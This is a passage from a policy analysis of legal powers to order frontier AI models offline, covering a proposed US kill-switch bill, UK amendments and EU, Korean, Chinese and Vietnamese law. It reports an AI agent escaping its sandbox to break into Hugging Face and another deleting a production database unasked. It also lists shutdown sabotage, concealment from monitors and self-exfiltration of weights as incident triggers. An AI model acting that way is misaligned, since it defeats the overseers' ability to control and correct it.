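Developers also gain influence over scope and timing. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued that a 90-day review would slow their releases, and the government cut the period to 30 days. Just Security notes that the order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

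Developers also benefit from the government's goodwill. The federal government is a significant customer for many of them, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Just Security suggests that large companies confident of their access may gain more by shaping officials' discretion than from comprehensive federal rules. They can present themselves as responsible partners of the state while making it harder for competitors to catch up.

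Smaller developers have less to gain. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will switch to closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) likewise argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors incumbents. Dickinson's objection that technology statutes entrench established companies therefore also applies to this informal arrangement.

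Even the leading developers want some rules to be mandatory. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluation of advanced models, and that Anthropic would eventually like common standards written into law. A company that already bears the burden of cooperating has an obvious interest in rules that bind its rivals too. Neither position amounts to support for giving governments the power to order withdrawals.

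### How a background threat works

Voluntary commitments have come with the threat of binding rules from the start. When the Biden administration announced the first AI commitments in July 2023, it also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends such pressure, which most legal scholars treat as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. He thinks a regulator's threats can be a sensible choice when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, as with a newly invented technology. He finds informal methods much harder to justify in a settled industry. Frontier AI fits his description now, but as officials learn which dangers recur and how to measure them, they lose the excuse for not writing rules.

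Brito, replying to Wu, objects to policymaking through "completely unenforceable threats". That objection does not apply to June 2026, when the government had an enforceable power and used it.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model how the threat of legislation leads polluters to accept voluntary agreements. Such agreements can save money because companies have more freedom in how they meet the goal and regulators have less to administer. A much simpler calculation than theirs applies the same logic to a withdrawal request.

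Suppose withdrawing a model now costs the developer *c*. If it refuses, an order follows with probability *p*. The order costs it *c* plus extra losses *s*, such as legal fees, a longer shutdown and damaged relations with the government. If no order follows, refusing costs nothing. The expected cost of refusing is therefore *p*(*c* + *s*), and a developer that wants to keep its costs down agrees when

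*p*(*c* + *s*) > *c*, which means *p* > *c*/(*c* + *s*).

If withdrawal would cost Tarn $50 million and an order would add $150 million in losses, the threshold is 50/200, or 25%. If Tarn sees a 40% chance of an order, refusing costs it $80 million on average, so it agrees to withdraw the model. If it sees a 10% chance, refusing costs $20 million on average, so it keeps the model online.

The threshold depends on what officials ask for. Cutting off a single customer might cost Tarn $1 million. With the same extra losses, it would agree even if it saw only a 1% chance of an order. Pulling its main product for weeks might cost $500 million, and Tarn would refuse unless it thought an order at least 77% likely. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. By its own account, it quickly cut off one customer on request but would not withdraw Fable 5. Its conduct fits equally well if it found the first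 request reasonable and the second mistaken.

If *s* is zero, the threshold rises to 100%. A developer then has no financial reason to agree early, because waiting for the order costs no more than complying with the request.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula doesn't account for whether the model is dangerous, so Tarn would withdraw a harmless model if the chance of an order were 30% and keep a deadly one online if it were 20%. We can partly fix this by adding *h*, the loss Tarn expects from lawsuits, departing customers or a bad conscience if the model stays up and no order comes. The threshold becomes (*c* − *h*)/(*c* + *s* − *h*). If *h* is $30 million, the threshold falls from 25% to about 12%, and if *h* is larger than *c*, Tarn withdraws the model without any threat. Officials who show a developer convincing evidence of danger raise *h*, so they need less of a threat.

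The probability of an order can also change. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats it as the outcome of a contest between lobbies that want the stricter policy and lobbies that oppose it. Instead of complying, a developer can likewise spend money to make an order less likely. It also has to guess the probability, which is harder when officials keep their criteria secret.

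A developer's decision also depends on other companies. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies threats against a whole industry, where each company is tempted to leave the costly work of preventing regulation to the others. This problem arises when the threat is a new law for all developers, but not when it is a licence requirement aimed at one. The calculation also leaves out how a developer's response affects later requests. Agreeing once may lead to more requests, and refusing may make officials less patient the next time.

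An agreement that suits both sides may still be bad for everyone else. Glachant finds that voluntary agreements made under threat of a pollution quota improve welfare and work better than the quota would. The economist Lars Gårn Hansen was more cautious in 1997. In his models, agreements can raise companies' costs and leave society worse off, and a legislature with an effective veto reduces this risk without removing it. All of these papers are theoretical and concern pollution, so they can show what is possible with AI but not what is likely. Hansen's point about the veto still raises a concern about the White House's framework, because senators have had to write to the administration to ask what it contains.

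### Voluntary in name only?

Critics reply that cooperation under these conditions is not voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls on Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". The Mondaq article *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns more mildly that developers that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations, so taking part may be close to mandatory in practice.

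The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Even Thierer, who argued for soft law in 2022, turned against this version of it, describing it to Nolan in August 2026 as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Defenders of background threats can answer that an agreement made under pressure is still an agreement, as when people settle a lawsuit because they fear losing in court. A developer can still refuse, as Anthropic did, and faces no legal penalty unless officials find a lawful basis for an order. The Constitution also limits informal pressure, at least where speech is involved.

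Frazier and Rozenshtein offer a more practical reply. They argue that without a settled voluntary process, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. They feared that the White House would improvise under pressure after a serious cyber threat, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Their prediction held up well. They published it on 26 May, and the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later, before the framework existed. But they wanted stable rules that people could contest, and the framework does not meet that standard because only selected companies have read it. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress.

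The secrecy is also unnecessary for most of what supporters want. The NSA may have to classify its tests so that nobody can train a model to score deceptively low on them. But developers could still contribute their expertise, share warnings and help update definitions if the public knew which models the framework covers and what happens when a company refuses. The White House did release the Joint Commitment in September, and Londoño (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways "a positive step" towards self-regulation.

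## The case for a statutory duty to comply

A statutory duty is an obligation set by legislation, with a named authority and a penalty. Supporters want Congress to settle in advance what officials and Anthropic had to argue out by phone on 12 June. They also want the law to specify what triggers the duty and to include a right of appeal. Developers could then build their safeguards around the trigger, and officials would not have to search for a legal power while a dangerous model stays online.

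Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a computer science degree, argues from the Anthropic case that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument "never designed for AI emergencies". Officials had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

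Three days after the Commerce Department's letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He finds the letter's legal basis plausible but calls the letter itself "standardless". He argues that Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

He also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something like this days earlier. Amodei wrote in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei could therefore refuse the request of 12 June without contradicting himself, because officials had offered neither an outside assessment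 nor a procedure.

Two campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, support a shutdown power as a minimum measure because they fear that people will lose control of AI systems. In *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the institute argues that software measures alone will not control highly superhuman AI, and calls for an off-switch in the chips, which it says it has prototyped. ControlAI's Connor Leahy welcomed Lieu's bill as a step but said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

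### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. A print of the bill on Lieu's website, dated 13 July, gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill applies to a company that operates a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial services.

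Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill covers more than state AI safety laws do because it includes products built on frontier models. She still expects few companies to meet the revenue test.

Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it had no 2025 revenue to count toward the bill's revenue test. If "such technology" in the revenue clause means one particular system, the Secretary could not order the withdrawal of any model in the calendar year of its release. If it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would easily qualify. The sponsors surely intend the second reading, and CISA could settle the matter, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. The annual updates also partly answer the objection that statutory definitions become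 outdated.

A developer that only publishes weights for download may fall outside the bill, since it offers no hosted service. CISA must consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions.

### The shutdown capability

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. The companies would also have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that they or the Secretary consider risky. They would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

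The agency must also consider requiring smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent customers to a backup or an earlier version, and must weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary does not have to try a smaller step first. The text is looser than Lieu's description of a response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when smaller steps would not be enough.

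### Which incidents would trigger an order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
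- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

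*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses both the Fable 5 case and a July incident in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The bill's triggers do not clearly fit either incident.

In the Fable 5 case, researchers typed prompts and the model did what they asked. It caused no deaths, and no one has reported that it hid anything from its monitors. The bill's examples of lost control all describe a system acting on its own, whereas here the goal came from the user. This weakens the argument, which a government lawyer could make, that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The exclusion for testing probably applies too, because Amazon's researchers found the flaw by probing the model for weaknesses.

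Tarn's water-plant jailbreak would likewise become a covered incident only once an attack had killed ten people or done $100 million in damage. Until then, officials would have to find another law or ask Tarn to act voluntarily.

The Hugging Face breach looks more like what the sponsors had in mind. But according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models, one of them unreleased, to attempt advanced attacks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports these facts along with the bill's exclusion for testing and its limit to systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because red-teaming takes place in "a controlled environment" and the agent had left its sandbox. OpenAI could answer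 that the breach was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

Some much smaller incidents might qualify, because the loss-of-control clause sets no minimum level of damage. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and afterwards wrote that it should have asked first. If that agent ran on a large enough model, the Secretary could perhaps call the deletion a breach of the operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill also leaves undefined. The bill might therefore allow an order over a lost database but not over a jailbreak that produces working malware.

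The sponsors could close the gap by letting the Secretary act on a "credible risk" of an incident. The bill already uses those words for the graduated steps, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, described the emergency power as if it worked that way. But it is easier for a company to check whether ten people have died than to predict which risks a Secretary will find credible. A wider trigger would sacrifice some predictability, which is the main argument for a statute.

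The bill would also leave export controls in place. In a case like Fable 5, the Commerce Department could send another letter, and the developer would be no better able to predict it than Anthropic was in June.

### From the order to the appeal

The bill does more to improve the procedure. Suppose a covered incident has occurred and the Secretary orders Tarn to shut down its model. As soon as practicable, Tarn must preserve the weights and the telemetry (the technical record of what the system did), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary must explain the order in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

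Tarn has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays offline while Tarn waits for an answer. The Secretary has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal, so Tarn may not know the result until the following Monday. Tarn can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. The bill does not specify whether the judges may suspend the order while the case is pending.

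Anthropic, which received an unexplained letter in June, would have benefited greatly from these rules. But the bill contains nothing like the third-party assessment that Amodei wanted, and the official who issued the order also decides the first appeal. The bill also does not appear to protect Tarn from customers who sue over the outage.

### What a fine of $20 million a day can do

A company that breaks the bill's general duties, for instance by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, risks a fine of up to $2 million a day. A company that violates the emergency provisions, including by defying an order, risks up to $20 million a day. Before imposing either fine, the Secretary must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider its culpability and any good-faith efforts it made.

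The maximum fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. If a model earns more than that, its developer would lose more revenue by obeying an order than it would pay in fines for defying it. But a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue.

Revenue overstates what a developer loses, though. A model that is offline costs nothing to run, and some of its users will switch to the company's other models. The fine is also uncertain, since the Secretary may set it lower or a court may strike it down. Let *R* be the model's annual revenue in billions of dollars, *m* the share of revenue left after running costs, *k* the share of the lost profit that the company recovers through its other models, and *q* the chance that it ends up paying the full fine. The fine outweighs the gain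 from staying online when

*R* < 7.3*q* / (*m*(1 − *k*)).

If the company keeps all its revenue as profit, recovers none of the lost profit and is certain to pay, the limit is $7.3 billion. If running costs take half the revenue and the company recovers half the lost profit, the limit rises to $29.2 billion. If the company also expects only a 50% chance of paying, the limit falls to $14.6 billion.

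Suppose withdrawing Tarn's main product for three weeks would cost it $500 million. The maximum fine for those 21 days is $420 million, so Tarn would save at least $80 million by ignoring the order if the fine were the only consequence.

A company that refused to comply would probably face more than a fine. The Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief". That presumably includes an injunction, and executives who defy an injunction risk being held in contempt of court. A company in open conflict with the government would also lose customers. The fine may therefore be enough to make the smaller covered companies comply, but the threat of a court order matters more for the largest ones. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties when it complied in June, but H.R. 9917 contains none. A fine tied to turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would at least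 increase with the company's size.

### The British "last-resort" powers

In Britain, the proposals for a shutdown power were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their technology suppliers. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed that regulations could empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the clause.

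The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Sobel's clause covers AI use by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would apply when people misuse a jailbroken model. In Tarn's case, the minister could act once attackers were inside a water plant's systems, before anyone had died. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used in an attack would still not be enough, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under this clause too.

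The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would regularly practise receiving a shutdown direction, and would have to complete a review before restarting. A company could go to the High Court over enforcement action such as closing its premises, and the judges could order compensation, which H.R. 9917 does not mention.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew its models. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's point that the government can regulate data centres because they are in the UK. In the same debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American action over Fable 5 as a reason to worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. An American order can cut off British users within hours, but the UK would struggle to enforce its own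 order against a model that runs on servers in Virginia.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a close copy of Sobel's clause in the House of Lords that August, so the Commons had evidently passed the bill without it. His version, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers any AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK, even if no UK data centre runs it. It also places duties directly on the companies that deploy such systems.

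Anyone who breaks the duties could go to prison for up to two years. As drafted, the offence applies to preparations such as installing equipment and holding exercises, and does not expressly cover a refusal to shut down. Ministers could receive powers to turn systems off themselves if they suspected an offence.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers called the power a "vital safety net". The government moved partway towards their position. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks. He promised a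 specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

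The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament, so no last-resort power had become law by then.

### Objections to a shutdown mandate

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea as science fiction. It imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its human controllers. A legal duty to keep a switch would not help people who can no longer reach it. The Future of Life Institute has a similar worry about software controls but concludes that the switch should be in the hardware.

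A shutdown mechanism could also cause harm if attackers gained control of it and cut off services that depend on the model. H.R. 9917 limits this danger by keeping the mechanism under the control of the company, whose engineers carry out orders sent by officials.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that even a legitimate order could hurt businesses that rely on a model. The sponsors point to the graduated response, which includes backups and earlier versions. This will reassure a hospital, for example, only if CISA requires the measures it has to "consider" and the hospital tests the older model before needing it.

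Bhargava expects opposition over cost, since building the capability is "costly and burdensome" and some existing systems lack it. This objection is probably weaker than it sounds for the main developers of hosted models, because Anthropic took two models offline in under five hours without any such law. The work may be harder for companies whose products use someone else's model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who cannot. Bhargava's experience lends this some support, as she says companies have begun to ask AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts.

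Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain the capability, which is the less disputed half of the bill. As he describes the poll, it did not cover whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to order a shutdown.

Foreign governments have a different complaint, which is that Washington could cut off technology they depend on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that critics in Britain think the country also needs to rely less on foreign suppliers. Foreign customers might worry less about a published trigger than about an unexplained letter. But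 under H.R. 9917 only the company that receives the order can appeal, so a hospital in Leeds that depends on the model could not challenge it.

### Where the American bills stand

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before its current term ends in early January. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November. If it does not pass, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him caucus chair.

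Lieu will have competition from the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own obligations in these areas, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that limit how strict state rules can be. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would let states keep stricter rules, but by the end of the month she had not released new bill text.

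Any bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. When Trump was asked in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be", but by September he opposed federal AI legislation altogether.

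## Withdrawal powers already in force in the EU and Asia

While American and British lawmakers debate shutdown powers, the EU, South Korea, China and Vietnam already have laws that let officials make a company stop offering an AI service. Of these, only the EU's law has a power aimed at general-purpose models themselves, the kind that frontier developers build. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against a model's "provider", the company that puts the model on the EU market.

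### From a document request to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has three powers of increasing severity (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the office learns of Tarn's water-plant jailbreak, it can require Tarn to hand over test results and other documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are not enough, or a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts for this and demand access through the API or to the source code.

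The office may then invite Tarn to a "structured dialogue" about fixes. If Tarn offers to train a new classifier, for example, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June served a similar purpose, but no statute made them binding.

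If the dialogue fails, the Commission can use Article 93 to "request" that Tarn meet its basic duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the dialogue is optional, and only a request to reduce a systemic risk requires an earlier evaluation. The Commission can request a withdrawal if it considers this "necessary and appropriate". The most severe measure therefore has one of the loosest conditions, although a court would probably expect strong reasons for it.

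In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches what customers already have. The difference matters little for a hosted model, because every answer comes from the developer's servers. Either measure would apply to the EU market, so Tarn could presumably comply by blocking users in the EU while still serving everyone else. Checking users' locations is much easier than checking their nationalities, which Anthropic would have had to do in June.

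### The fine behind the request

Article 101 makes an Article 93 request binding by allowing fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of a company's worldwide revenue, or about 55 days of its EU revenue if it earns a fifth of its revenue there. Losing all EU revenue for 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, would cost such a company about 1% of its turnover, a third of the maximum fine. The company would therefore have a strong financial reason to obey an order for a short withdrawal. If the withdrawal lasted several months, a single fine might cost less than complying, though the Commission could probably fine the company again if it kept refusing.

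The EU also has a voluntary promise on withdrawal, which shows how much difference the fine makes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while Meta has not. Perez quotes a measure in the code that commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its systemic risks are not acceptable. This is more explicit than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments, but each company still judges whether the risks are acceptable, whereas the Commission makes that judgment under Article 93.

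### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office prefers to start informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission FAQ, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office will turn to formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme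 cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

By mid-October the office had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations over the summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. By early December the Commission had not announced a request to withdraw any model.

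The Act might not cover the summer's incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Lieu's bill has a similar gap. Providers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 also generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Could Brussels act within hours?

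Article 93 sets no waiting period, but providers have a right to be heard. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces the clause that gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before officials impose a measure. In urgent cases, officials can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

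The European Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case that could end in a fine, under Article 5(3) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must point to an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and to evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act (a prima facie infringement). The article sets no time limit on the measures. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

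The infringement requirement could be an obstacle in Tarn's case. If Tarn had tested its model carefully and a government laboratory found the jailbreak anyway, Tarn may not have broken any rule. The Commission would then have to use Article 93, which allows withdrawal without a breach, and justify skipping the hearing.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, challenged the legal basis of the emergency route in April. It argued that EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems (the finished products), not against the models inside them, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act itself lacks. It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard and that stopping one model could affect many products built on it. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

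The association's objection about legal basis is serious because the regulation relies on clauses of the Act about evaluations and fines, not emergency stops. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn, so an interim measure only lets it do so sooner. It is also unclear which penalty would apply to a company that ignored an interim measure, since Article 101 fines are for failing to comply with requests under Article 93. The Commission could still fine the company for the underlying infringement.

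The same regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. That period applies before a fine, so it would delay the penalty for refusing to withdraw a model but not the withdrawal itself.

In theory, the Commission could probably order a model off the EU market within a day if it already had convincing evidence, but it may lack the staff to gather that evidence so quickly. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the new enforcement team at 38 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office was also still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information months after the first break-ins, which suggests a slower pace.

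### South Korea, China and Vietnam

South Korea's power is the closest of the three to an emergency stop. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" from developers, service providers or users to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They need good cause to refuse. If attackers were preparing to use Tarn's model against a Korean water plant, an agency could request a shutdown before anyone died, which the Secretary of Homeland Security could not do under Lieu's bill.

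The Korean law is weaker on preparation, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one might claim good cause for failing to use it. The clause also sets no fine of its own for a refusal. Perez doubts the clause would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government without an institution to organise its use.

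South Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, does carry a fine, but it works more slowly. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation only after investigating and finding that it has breached its duties, such as managing safety risks. The Act also funds research into how to carry out the emergency shutdowns that agencies can already request under the older law.

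Chinese regulators can suspend whole services, mainly to control content. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or "the circumstances are serious". This wording seems to allow them to suspend a service in a serious case without first issuing a warning, although Perez describes suspension as the last step in an escalation.

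A second set of Chinese rules, covering AI services that imitate human interaction, took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and regulators can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. That is a small sum for a large developer, so the threat of losing the service presumably matters much more.

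Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by promptly fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm alone during a transition period of 12 to 18 months. Officials could therefore suspend an old system before it hurt anyone, but would have to wait for an incident before suspending a new one with the same flaw.

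### What forty instruments leave out

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Six are the AI Act, the two Korean laws, the two Chinese laws and the Vietnamese law. The seventh is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

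Perez included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and corporate safety frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He does not claim to have covered every country.

The details of the seven are more informative than the figure of seven in forty, which depends partly on how he counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and none of them requires a stop. If they counted as one, the figure would be seven in 28. Others, such as the OECD's AI principles and the companies' own frameworks, are voluntary and so could not contain a binding requirement.

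None of these powers provides for coordination between the companies that run different parts of a system. Suppose a customer has built an automated purchasing agent on Tarn's model, and the agent's program runs on a cloud company's server. The program can still carry out instructions it has already received after Tarn shuts off the model, and the model stays available to everyone else if the customer stops the program. The AI Act requires the companies involved with a high-risk system to notify one another and the authorities of certain problems, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

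Preserving evidence gets almost as little attention. China's 2026 rules require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store "the relevant records", without specifying which. Perez found no instrument in force that sets out what a company must preserve in a shutdown. Without logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether attackers used a jailbreak before the model went offline.

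The laws also don't specify who may allow a model to return or what evidence that person needs. US officials had to improvise both in June. The Commission could set similar terms through binding commitments, but Article 93 provides for such commitments in the dialogue before a withdrawal, not after one. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons and the conditions for resuming service, and that it expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

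California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to take a model offline. Reportable incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Developers that fail to report risk civil penalties.

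## The case for relying on existing emergency economic powers

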